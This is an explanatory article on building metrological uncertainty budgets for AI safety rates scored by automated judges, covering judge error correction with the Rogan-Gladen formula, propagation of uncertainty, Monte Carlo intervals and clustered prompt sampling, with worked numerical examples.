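# Uncertainty budgets for AI safety rates scored by automated judges

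## What a safety rate measures and what an uncertainty budget is

A safety rate is the share of a language model's responses, on a chosen set of test prompts, that count as acceptable. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and other researchers use them to compare models or to measure how often an attack gets past a model's refusals. Test sets are usually too large for people to read every response, so a program often decides which ones are acceptable. An uncertainty budget is a table that lists each source of doubt in a measurement, estimates its size, and combines the estimates into a single figure. Laboratories that measure masses, lengths and concentrations use these budgets, and a developer could draw one up for a safety rate.

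Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 reports a harmless rate of 98.80% (± 0.30%) on single-turn requests about suicide and self-harm, where each conversation is one user message and one reply. This rate is for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product such as a chat app adds to every conversation. The equivalent harm rate is 1.20%, with the same ± 0.30 points.

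It is hard to tell what the ± covers, because Anthropic does not define it alongside the safety results or say how many prompts this test used. A ± commonly means either half the width of a 95% interval or one standard error. If the only uncertainty came from randomly sampling independent responses, a ± of this size would require about 5,060 responses under the first meaning and about 1,320 under the second. Neither meaning accounts for possible errors in the labels.

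### From prompt to percentage

A safety rate depends on which prompts the evaluators choose. Anthropic's general test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and its suicide and self-harm figure also pools all the languages tested. Another team with the same brief would have written different prompts, some easier to refuse and some harder, and got a different percentage from the same model. A model will also tend to pass or fail a question and its Hindi translation together, so a thousand related prompts provide less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

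A language model normally builds its reply by drawing each next piece of text at random from a list of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can get a safe reply on one run and an unsafe reply on the next. The settings also affect the score. Anthropic averages over runs with and without the model's "thinking" mode, and the same model scores 99.82% with the system prompt of the claude.ai app. That gap is systematic. The model with the system prompt and the model without it are different things to measure, and the score for one gives only a little information about the other.

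A judge is the trained classifier or prompted language model that labels each response harmful or harmless. Anthropic names a Claude model as the grader in its test of political even-handedness but names no grader for the suicide and self-harm figure, so an automated judge is likely but not certain there. The labelling rule had a large effect, whether a person or a model applied it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the previous model in the line, scored 99.65% on the same test. Anthropic attributes Sonnet 5's fall of 0.85 percentage points to its more frequent suggestions of substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, which Anthropic counts as potentially harmful. A judge with slightly different instructions might label those responses harmless. If that explanation is right, the treatment of one kind of response accounts for the whole fall, which is nearly three times the stated ±.

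Researchers measure how often a judge errs by comparing its labels with human labels, which they treat as correct for this purpose and call reference labels. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a response whose reference label is harmful, and specificity is the probability that it passes a response whose reference label is harmless. Suppose harm is rare, and people have labelled 20 of 1,000 responses harmful and the other 980 harmless. The judge flags 16 of the 20, a sensitivity of 80%, and passes 970 of the 980, a specificity of about 99%. It therefore flags 26 responses, 16 correctly and 10 wrongly. The apparent harm rate, which is the share of responses the judge flags, is 2.6%, while the harm rate by the reference labels is 2.0%. The apparent rate is too high even though the judge missed 4 harmful responses, because it also wrongly flagged 10 of the far more numerous harmless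 ones.

Judge errors matter a great deal at a published harm rate of 1.20%. A judge that wrongly flagged 12 of every 1,000 harmless responses would produce that rate for a model that gave no harmful responses. A judge could also err in the other direction. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the harmful responses, it would report a true harm rate of 2.40% as 1.20%.

The last step is averaging, which requires choosing weights. If Arabic is one of seven languages and makes up a tenth of the prompts, it can count for a tenth of the result or, if the languages are weighted equally, for a seventh. The two weightings give different rates whenever the model behaves differently in Arabic.

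### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, faced a similar disorder. By early 1979, 21 laboratories had replied to an international questionnaire on uncertainty. Almost all of them wanted a common procedure for stating it, but they did not agree on what that procedure should be. This eventually led to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, known as the GUM. Its central text is now *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. A draft volume of worked examples, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2024), covers subjects as varied as the acidity of a solution, the breaking force of steel rope and national inventories of greenhouse gas emissions. Like a safety rate, an emissions inventory is not read directly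 off an instrument.

The measurand is the precisely specified quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. How precise the specification has to be depends on the accuracy wanted. In the GUM's example, the length of a steel bar about a metre long can be given to the nearest millimetre without mentioning temperature, but giving it to the nearest micrometre requires stating the temperature and air pressure, because at that scale the length varies with both. A harmless rate reported to a hundredth of a percentage point needs a similarly detailed specification, including the population of prompts, the languages and their weights, the model's settings, and a rule for what counts as harmful. If that rule is vague, some uncertainty remains however much data is collected. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty.

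In this vocabulary, error is the difference between the measured value and the true one. Nobody knows the true value, so nobody knows the error either. Uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what one knows. A result can be almost exactly right and still have a large uncertainty. It can also have a large error and a small uncertainty, which is more dangerous. This can happen because unrecognised systematic effects, which are likely in an unchecked judge, add to the error but not to the uncertainty.

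JCGM divides evaluations of uncertainty into Type A, which uses statistical analysis of repeated observations, and Type B, which uses anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, earlier data or expert judgement. Running the same prompts ten times and computing the scatter would be a Type A evaluation. Taking a judge's error rate from a published validation on other data would be Type B. The labels describe only how an uncertainty was evaluated, not whether the effect behind it is random or systematic. Both types are expressed as standard deviations and treated the same way in the total.

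A standard uncertainty is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. The combined standard uncertainty covers all the components. If they are independent and each shifts the result one for one, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying it by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, gives the expanded uncertainty, which is the half-width of an interval around the result. With k = 2 and a roughly normal distribution, the interval has a confidence level of about 95%. The GUM requires the reporter to state k every time, because a reader of "± 0.30%" needs it to recover the standard uncertainty and combine it with others.

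### A budget for a kitchen scale

*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) describes the usual columns of an uncertainty budget. Each line lists a source of uncertainty, its size, the probability distribution assumed for it, and a divisor that converts the size into a standard uncertainty. Another column gives the sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. (This is unrelated to a judge's sensitivity.) The final column gives each line's share of the total variance.

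A kitchen scale can illustrate how to fill in an uncertainty budget. In this example with invented numbers, someone weighs a bag of flour ten times on a scale that displays whole grams. The readings average 503.0 g, with a standard deviation of 1.6 g.

| Source | Type | Size | Distribution | Divisor | Standard uncertainty | Coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of ten weighings | A | 1.6 g | Normal | √10 | 0.51 g | 1 | 75% |
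| Display in whole grams | B | ± 0.5 g | Rectangular | √3 | 0.29 g | 1 | 25% |
| **Combined** | | | | | **0.58 g** | | |
| **Expanded (k = 2)** | | | | | **1.2 g** | | |

We divide by √10 because the result is an average of ten readings, and averages scatter less than single readings do. We divide by √3 because a display of 503 could mean any value from 502.5 g to 503.5 g, all equally likely, and the standard deviation of this rectangular distribution is its half-width divided by √3. The result so far is 503.0 ± 1.2 g, with k = 2.

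Now suppose the owner places a certified 500 g weight on the scale and it reads 504 g, which is 4 g too high. Averaging more weighings of the flour would never have revealed this error. JCGM assumes that whoever reports a result has made every effort to find significant systematic effects and has corrected for every one they recognised. The uncertainty of the correction then goes into the budget as its own line, but the 4 g does not, because the correction has already removed it.

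The corrected mass of the flour is 499.0 g. If the certificate's tolerance and the scatter in the test weight readings give the correction a standard uncertainty of 0.8 g, the combined standard uncertainty rises from 0.58 g to 0.99 g and the result becomes 499.0 ± 2.0 g. This interval is wider than the uncorrected one and does not overlap it, so anyone who relied on the uncorrected interval would have had too much confidence in a wrong mass.

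The correction now accounts for about 65% of the variance. Piano gives a similar example, the measurement of a 50 mm length, in which instrument calibration contributes about two thirds of the variance, repeatability 30% and resolution very little. A laboratory in this position gains little from more repeat readings and should spend its money on a better calibration. The budget shows this, which is one of the main reasons to draw one up.

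A judge with known error rates is like the scale that reads 4 g high. The counterpart of the certified weight is the calibration set, a collection of responses that have both a reference label and a judge label. Researchers use it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. JCGM permits a laboratory to ignore a correction that is tiny compared with the combined uncertainty. The correction to a harm rate near 1% is seldom that small, because a judge with 99% specificity produces false alarms at about the same rate as the harm itself. The comparison with a certified weight is imperfect because the people who supply reference labels disagree with one another, whereas the weight is known far more exactly than anything a kitchen scale can show.

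### Categories, quantities and rates

The GUM deals with quantities, but "harmful" is a category. In the international vocabulary of metrology, it would be a nominal property, one that has no magnitude, like a blood group or the colour of a paint sample. The current edition of the vocabulary states that measurement does not apply to nominal properties and uses the term "examination" instead. Metrologists disagree about whether this distinction makes sense. NIST, the United States' national metrology institute, uses "measurement" for both quantities and nominal properties.

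The GUM applies to a safety rate even though it has no procedure for the individual labels. If each harmful response is scored 1 and each harmless response 0, the rate is the average score, which is a quantity between 0 and 1. A safety rate therefore turns labels into a quantity, whereas conformity assessment, the one part of the GUM suite that handles categories, turns a quantity into a label. For example, a laboratory measures the concentration of mercury in waste water and uses the result to classify the water as conforming or not conforming.

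A proposal from the United Kingdom's National Physical Laboratory addresses uncertainty in individual labels. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) suggest that a classifier should return a probability for every possible class instead of a single label. This list of probabilities serves the same purpose as a probability distribution for a length or a mass. To summarise it in one number, they look for a statistic that is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Several statistics meet this requirement but give different values. For a two-way classification with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the seven statistics they compare range from 0.33 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Metrologists have not settled on one. This matters little here, because Bilson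 and colleagues recommend using the full list of probabilities, rather than any summary, to carry uncertainty into a later calculation.

Their formulas for that later calculation apply directly to a rate. If a response is harmful with probability p, and is scored 1 if harmful and 0 if not, its expected score is p and the variance of the score is p(1 − p). Over N responses, the estimated harm rate is the average of the individual probabilities. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the variance of this estimate is the sum of the p(1 − p) terms divided by N².

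Both conditions behind this are hard for a safety judge to meet. The probabilities have to be right, so that nine in ten of the responses given a 0.9 are harmful. The mistakes also have to be independent, which is doubtful when one judge with one set of instructions labels everything. If it mislabels one of the ice-cube replies, it will probably mislabel them all, and the errors will add up, whereas the formula assumes that they largely cancel. In one of the case studies by Bilson and colleagues, a classifier's probabilities became much less accurate when only the year of the data changed. The classifier, trained to recognise types of land cover in satellite images from 2020, mislabelled 1.2% of the test pixels from that year and 5.7% of those from 2021. The average penalty for its probabilities rose from 0.08 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing how common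 each class is. A safety judge faces a similar change in data when it is checked on one model's responses and then used on the next model's.

Qualitative chemical analysis is a closer precedent, and Bilson and colleagues also drew on it. It ends in a classification, such as whether an athlete's sample contains a banned substance or whether fire debris contains an accelerant. *Assessment of performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*, a guide published in 2021 by the European network Eurachem and the international body CITAC, starts from the error rates of the whole test procedure and treats false response rates as fundamental to establishing reliability. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, and the false negative rate is one minus sensitivity. Estimating these rates for a judge requires only its labels on a set of cases with known answers, not class probabilities,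 so they suit the many judges that return only a verdict.

According to a page on Eurachem's *Working Groups*, while drafting its guidance the group held that a laboratory should assess at least the more important of its two false response rates, and preferably both. The finished guide makes no recommendation on whether laboratories should routinely report uncertainty with a qualitative result, and accreditation does not currently require it. Eurachem also warns that low false response rates are difficult to establish reliably in practice. It is similarly difficult to establish whether a judge's specificity is 99.0% or 99.8%, and at a harm rate of 1.20% that difference determines whether most of the flags are false.

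Chemists can also describe a single positive result by its posterior probability, the probability that the case is truly positive given the evidence. Stephen Ellison, one of the guide's editors, presented this measure at a workshop on the guide (Chemistry International, 2023). In the invented example of 1,000 responses, 16 of the 26 flags were correct, so a flagged response had a 62% chance of being harmful, even though the specificity was about 99%. An earlier paper, *Quantifying uncertainty in qualitative analysis*, treated such analysis as a classification problem and concluded that Bayes' theorem suits it best because it gives a single figure that reflects both false positives and false negatives.

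The precedent does not extend to a safety rate. A doping laboratory must defend its verdict on one athlete's sample, whereas a model developer reports what share of thousands of responses was harmful, and no single verdict matters much. Eurachem lists strategies for estimating the false response rates and ways of expressing confidence in a result, but nothing on the share of positives in a whole batch. A short piece of algebra links the two error rates to that share.

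## Theory: how judge errors pass into the reported rate

### The measurement equation

A judge flags a response either because the response is harmful and the judge catches it, or because the response is harmless and the judge raises a false alarm. Harmful responses are a share θ of the total, and the judge catches a fraction q1 of them (its sensitivity). Harmless responses are the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − q0 of those, where q0 is its specificity. The apparent harm rate p is the sum:

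p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

For the earlier invented example, the equation gives 1.6% + 1.0% = 2.6%, which matches the count of 26 flags in 1,000.

The equation is exact for any judge if q1 and q0 are its rates on the responses under test. In practice, researchers estimate those rates on a calibration set and assume they are the same on the responses under test.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, rearrange the equation as a straight line, p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J is Youden's J, or q1 + q0 − 1. The line starts at the false alarm rate, because a judge goes on raising false alarms even when a model does no harm at all. Its slope is J, so a one-point rise in the true harm rate raises the apparent rate by only J points. Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

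θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They treat correct answers as the positive class, whereas we use harmful responses. Their formulas still hold, because this change only swaps q1 with q0 and θ with 1 − θ.

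A second invented example will serve as the base case from here on. A judge flags 30 of 1,000 responses, so p is 3.0%. On a calibration set it flagged 90 of 100 harmful items and passed 392 of 400 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.98 and J is 0.88. The corrected harm rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1.14%. By this estimate, about 11 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, the judge flagged about 10 of them, and the other 20 or so flags are false alarms.

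The formula needs J to be above zero. A judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often has a J of zero, and no correction can recover the true rate from its flags. The corrected rate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its estimated false alarm rate. If this judge had flagged 12 responses instead of 30, the formula would give −0.9%. That would suggest that the specificity on the test responses was better than 98%, that chance had produced unusually few flags, or both. When the raw rate is very low, the judge's false alarm rate therefore cannot be much higher than the raw rate.

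### When the raw rate is too high and when it is too low

False alarms push the raw rate up and misses pull it down. They cancel when (1 − q0)(1 − θ) equals (1 − q1)θ, which happens at a harm rate of

(1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)]

On average, the raw rate is too high when the true harm rate is below this threshold and too low when it is above. In the base example the threshold is 0.02 / 0.12, or 16.7%, even though the judge's miss rate for harmful responses is five times its false-flag rate for harmless ones.

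| True harm rate | Average raw rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | +2.0 |
| 1% | 2.9% | +1.9 |
| 5% | 6.4% | +1.4 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 46.0% | −4.0 |

The same judge can therefore overstate the rate in an ordinary test and understate it under a strong attack. Suppose a new defence cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 1%. The reported rate would fall, on average, from 46.0% to 2.9%, so a fifty-fold reduction would look like a sixteen-fold one.

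Judge errors also distort comparisons between two fairly safe models. If their true harm rates are 1% and 2%, the judge reports 2.9% and 3.8%, so the second model's rate appears only about 30% higher than the first's instead of twice as high.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The correction removes an error of almost two points, but it relies on estimated error rates. JCGM (2008) gives a general method for this situation, which begins with a measurement model, a function that turns the input quantities into the measurand. Here the function is the Rogan-Gladen formula and the inputs are p, q0 and q1. The law of propagation of uncertainty then multiplies each input's standard uncertainty by its sensitivity coefficient, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root.

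Each coefficient is the partial derivative of the result with respect to one input. For p it is 1/J. Specificity, q0, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the quotient rule gives [J − (p + q0 − 1)] / J². Since p + q0 − 1 equals J·θ, this simplifies to (1 − θ)/J. The same steps give −θ/J for sensitivity, which is negative because the upward correction for missed harm is smaller when the judge catches more of it.

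All three inputs are proportions, so the standard uncertainty of each is the familiar square root of q(1 − q)/m, where m is the number of items behind it. The base example gives this budget:

| Input | Evidence | Standard uncertainty (points) | Coefficient | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent harm rate, p | 30 of 1,000 flagged | 0.54 | 1.14 | 0.61 | 38% |
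| Specificity, q0 | 392 of 400 passed | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 62% |
| Sensitivity, q1 | 90 of 100 flagged | 3.00 | −0.013 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| **Corrected harm rate, θ = 1.14%** | | | | **1.00** | |

These budget lines cover only the judge's errors and the random sampling of independent responses. Related prompts, repeated runs and disagreement among labellers would need separate lines.

The combined standard uncertainty is 1.00 point, nearly twice the 0.54 points that a developer would attach to the raw rate. With a coverage factor of 2, the raw result would be 3.0 ± 1.1%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 1.14%. As with the kitchen scale, the raw interval is narrower only because it does not account for a systematic error.

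Written out in symbols, the sum of the squared contributions is

u²(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

where n is the number of test responses, m0 the number of harmless calibration items and m1 the number of harmful ones. Lee and colleagues reach the same formula by the delta method, a standard tool in statistics. The agreement is no coincidence, and it is not independent confirmation either: both methods replace the curved function by its tangent at the estimated values. It does mean that a developer who wants an uncertainty budget can use the statisticians' formula directly, with each of its terms as one line of the table.

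Both derivations assume that the inputs are independent, which is reasonable if the calibration items are separate from the test responses. If the labellers drew the calibration set from the test responses, the same items would affect several inputs, and the sum would need covariance terms for those inputs.

### Why false alarms dominate

Sensitivity is the least certain input in the base example, at 3.00 points against 0.70 for specificity, yet it contributes about a twentieth as much as specificity does because its coefficient contains θ. Sensitivity applies only to the 1% of responses that are harmful, and specificity applies to the rest.

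A few calibration labels can change the corrected harm rate substantially. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of the 400 harmless calibration items, giving a specificity of 98%. If it had wrongly flagged 12, the specificity would have been 97% and the corrected rate exactly zero, while 4 wrong flags would have given a specificity of 99% and a corrected rate of 2.25%. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise the corrected rate only from 1.14% to 1.28%.

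JCGM also describes a way to find a contribution without calculus, which is useful as a check. The contribution is half the difference between the result with the input raised by its standard uncertainty and the result with it lowered by the same amount. The corrected rate is 1.92% with a specificity of 98.7% and 0.34% with a specificity of 97.3%, so the contribution is 0.79 points, as in the table.

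Judging more responses helps little. With 10,000 test responses and the same calibration set, the contribution from p falls from 0.61 to 0.19 points, but the contribution from specificity stays at 0.79, so the combined uncertainty only falls to 0.81. To reach an expanded uncertainty of 0.30 points with a coverage factor of 2, a developer would need more than 11,000 harmless calibration items for this judge, even with unlimited judged responses.

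The same limit applies to an average over several tests. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors that a laboratory calibrates against one standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and then connects in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total, but the correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction. An error in a shared calibration set likewise affects every rate corrected with it. If a developer averages ten corrected rates like the one in the base example, each from its own 1,000 responses, and treats them as independent, the calculated uncertainty is 0.32 points. The correct figure is 0.81 points, because all ten corrections use the same estimate of specificity.

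Sharing a calibration set helps, however, in comparing two models. When one corrected rate is subtracted from the other, the false alarm rate subtracted in each cancels, leaving (pA − pB)/J. Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of one model's responses and 5.0% of another's, with 1,000 responses from each. The difference in harm rates is 2.3 points with a standard uncertainty of about 1.0, whereas treating the two corrected rates as independent would give about 1.5. The cancellation requires the judge to have the same error rates on both models' responses, which is a strong assumption if the models write differently.

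### Which responses people should label

Human labels are expensive, so it matters how a laboratory divides them. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the split that gives the shortest interval when the total number of labels is fixed:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

The first factor is the ratio of passed to flagged responses, so the rule assigns more labels to harmless items when flags are rare. The second shifts labels towards whichever kind of item the judge gets wrong more often. Since the error rates are unknown in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then using rough estimates from it to divide the remaining labels.

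For the base example, with its 500 labels, the rule gives a ratio of about 14.5 to 1.

| Harmful items | Harmless items | Combined standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 32 (the rule) | 468 | 0.95 |
| 12 (exact minimum) | 488 | 0.95 |

The rule misses the exact minimum because Lee and colleagues derive it for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are close to 1, so that p approximates θ well. At low harm rates the approximation is poor even for a judge as good as this one, with p at 3.0% and θ at 1.14%. Missing the minimum adds almost no uncertainty here, because the uncertainty changes very slowly near that point. An even split, by contrast, is clearly wasteful. A pilot of ten harmless items is also too small to measure a specificity of 98%, since it would contain no errors about four times in five, so it can only guide the allocation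 roughly.

At a harm rate of 1.14%, people would have to read nearly 9,000 responses to collect 100 harmful ones. Reading only the responses the judge flagged would make its sensitivity appear to be 100%, because every harmful item found would be one the judge had caught. A laboratory can instead collect harmful items elsewhere, for example from a model that produces them more often. The Rogan-Gladen formula allows this because q1 and q0 do not depend on how common harm is in the calibration set. However, the judge must be as likely to catch these items as the evaluated model's harmful responses, and crude harmful replies may be easier to catch than subtle ones.

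Another option is to do without the judge. If people labelled 500 randomly chosen test responses and counted the harmful ones, the standard uncertainty at a harm rate of 1.14% would be about 0.47 points, less than half of what the judge and the correction achieve with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than labelling alone. With unlimited test responses and a large, randomly drawn calibration set, it does so when

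θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0) + θ·q1(1 − q1) ] / J²

The left side is the variance of a single human label and is largest when half the responses are harmful. It is very small when harm is rare, so the judge has to be extremely accurate to meet the condition. At a harm rate of 1.14% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge needs a specificity of about 99.2%.

This comparison somewhat understates the judge's value, because a laboratory can reuse a calibration set for every model on which the judge's error rates hold, whereas labels on one model's responses give only that model's harm rate. For a single model with a low harm rate, though, a developer who can obtain 500 labels should consider using them to estimate the harm rate directly.

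### An interval that runs below zero

With a coverage factor of 2, the base example gives a harm rate of 1.14 ± 2.00%, or an interval from −0.9% to 3.1%. A harm rate cannot be negative, but the formula for the interval does not include this limit. The formula makes the interval symmetric around the result, so the lower end falls below zero when the half-width is larger than the result, as it is here.

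Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 for the prevalence of disease. It has three changes:

- Each sample gains a few imaginary observations. For a 95% interval, the test set gains about two flagged and two passed responses, and each half of the calibration set gains one correct and one incorrect judgement.
- The centre of the interval shifts slightly, to allow for the way the corrected rate depends on the estimates of q0 and q1.
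- Any part of the interval below 0 or above 1 is cut off.

The imaginary observations matter most when a sample contains no errors. If the judge had passed all 400 harmless items, the ordinary formula would give its specificity an uncertainty of zero, even though the judge could still raise false alarms on other items. Adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success makes the estimate 401/402, with a standard uncertainty of 0.25 percentage points.

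The adjustments have little effect in the base example. The imaginary observations move the estimate from 1.14% to 1.08%, the shift moves the centre to 1.05%, and the standard uncertainty rises to 1.05 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −1.0% to 3.1%, and the last step cuts it to 0% to 3.1%. This removes the negative values but keeps the assumption of a symmetric spread that produced them.

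JCGM's first supplement to the GUM replaces this assumption with a simulation, known as Monte Carlo propagation. The supplement recommends it for several situations, including an estimate that is about the same size as its uncertainty and inputs with lopsided distributions. The base example has both. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each input a probability distribution instead of just a standard uncertainty.
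2. Draw one value at random from each distribution and calculate the result.
3. Repeat this many times; JCGM's worked examples often use a million draws.
4. Sort the results and read the interval off the sorted list.

The simulation needs no derivatives or coverage factor, and its interval need not be symmetric. JCGM shows the benefit in calibrating a microwave power meter, where the measurand is a small power loss that cannot be negative. When the best estimates of the inputs are zero, the standard method, even with higher-order terms, gives a 95% interval from −98 to 98 millionths, which implies an even chance that the loss is negative. The simulation gives 0 to 150 millionths. The two methods agree much more closely when the loss is about five times its uncertainty.

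The natural distributions for the judge's inputs follow from the counts. With a flat prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives each input a beta distribution, a type of curve confined to that range. The curve for specificity has a longer tail on its lower side because eight false alarms in 400 could occur if the true specificity were 96%, two points below the estimate of 98%, but not if it were 100%.

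Even so, about 17% of the simulated harm rates fall below zero, and the middle 95% run from roughly −1.2% to 2.9%. The simulation solved the power meter's problem because that loss is a sum of two squares, which cannot be negative. The Rogan-Gladen formula subtracts the false alarm rate from the apparent rate, so the result is negative whenever a draw's false alarm rate exceeds its apparent rate.

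Such pairs contradict the measurement equation, because with a useful judge the true apparent rate cannot be lower than the false alarm rate. The remedy is to discard them, which amounts to adding the prior knowledge that θ is not negative. JCGM leaves prior knowledge about the result outside the supplement's scope but notes that users can adapt the method to include it. In the base example, the shortest interval that holds 95% of the remaining draws runs from 0% to about 2.7%.

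Discarding the draws that give negative harm rates also raises the average simulated rate from about 1.0% to 1.3%. A developer who reports this interval should therefore say which estimate goes with it and that the calculation excluded negative rates. JCGM adds that when simulation is the more suitable method, an uncertainty budget is only a qualitative tool. The 62% share for specificity is then a guide to where more labels would help, but it is not an exact fraction of the interval's width.

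## Sampling theory: prompts, repeated responses and rates near zero

In the base example, the apparent harm rate had a standard uncertainty of 0.54 percentage points, calculated with a formula for independent draws applied to the 1,000 responses. But test prompts often come in related groups, and evaluators sometimes collect several responses to each prompt. Either can make the formula wrong, and the size and direction of the error depend on what the rate is meant to describe.

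### These prompts or all prompts like them

A harm rate of 3% on 1,000 prompts could describe those 1,000 prompts or all prompts like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The report discusses correct answers, but the same distinction applies to harmless ones.

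The average score usually estimates both the rate for the prompt set and the rate for prompts in general, but the two estimates have different uncertainties. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case, restated here in terms of harm. Suppose a model always responds harmfully to half the prompts in a set and never to the other half. Every run on that set gives exactly 50%, so the rate for the set has no sampling uncertainty. A new set of similar prompts would contain a slightly different share of prompts that draw harmful responses, so the rate for prompts in general is still uncertain.

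Statisticians disagree about when the fixed set is the right target. Ye recommends it for reporting performance on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, would use it only when the specific questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions, because most tests are meant to measure an underlying ability. Wang's position seems more convincing for a published safety rate. Readers want to know how a model will handle untested requests, so they need the generalized rate. The fixed set is a better target when a developer reruns the same prompts after each change to a model to see whether the results changed.

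Neither target fully solves the problem of where the prompts came from. The usual theory assumes that evaluators drew them at random from an infinite population, but in practice a team writes or collects them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the 100 most recent problems from a coding website and calls it an idealisation to treat them as a random sample. An interval for the generalized harm rate applies, at best, to the prompts that the same team might have written from the same brief. Real users may ask for different things, so either the budget needs a separate line for that difference or the measurand needs a narrower definition.

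### Related prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the standard methods of survey statistics to language model testing. The ordinary standard error for independent prompts with one response each, √[θ(1 − θ)/n], measures uncertainty in the generalized rate because it treats the prompts themselves as a random sample.

When prompts come in related groups, or clusters, Miller adds a term for every pair of responses in the same cluster. The term is the product of the two responses' deviations from the average score, divided by n². If responses in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the method to Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into ten languages.

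| Test | What a cluster shares | Average questions per cluster | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A problem, in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The design effect, a quantity from survey sampling, explains most of this pattern. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, and for clusters of equal size it is

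1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation. This correlation is 0 when related prompts are no more alike than unrelated ones and 1 when they always get the same result. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Working backwards from the MGSM ratio of 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the base example were really 100 requests in ten languages, with the same ρ of 0.28. They would carry about as much information as 280 unrelated prompts, and the standard uncertainty of the apparent harm rate would rise from 0.54 to 1.01 points. After the correction for judge errors, the combined uncertainty would rise from 1.00 to 1.40 points. Prompt sampling would then contribute more to the variance than the judge's specificity.

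Clustered standard errors become unreliable when harm is rare, because a few clusters determine them. If 30 harmful responses among 100 clusters of ten completely fill three clusters, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.71 percentage points. If they fall in 30 different clusters, it gives 0.46, slightly less than the ordinary formula. One more cluster with harmful responses could change the standard error considerably, so a developer should publish the number of clusters that contain any harm.

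*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems in which each template yields many variants. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template draws contained the true score 51% of the time.

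With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but on held-out data it grew by a factor of 3.5. The gap arose because the comparison draws used up a large share of the available templates, so they varied less than draws from an infinite population would. The formula did well on interval coverage, which is a fairer test of it for the generalized rate. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of 2.8, coverage rose to 93%.

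Estimating the correction from the evaluated set alone worked less well. When Qiu resampled whole clusters, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, coverage was 85% with ten templates and 53% with coding tasks from two software repositories. Coverage was zero with tasks from one repository, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 clusters.

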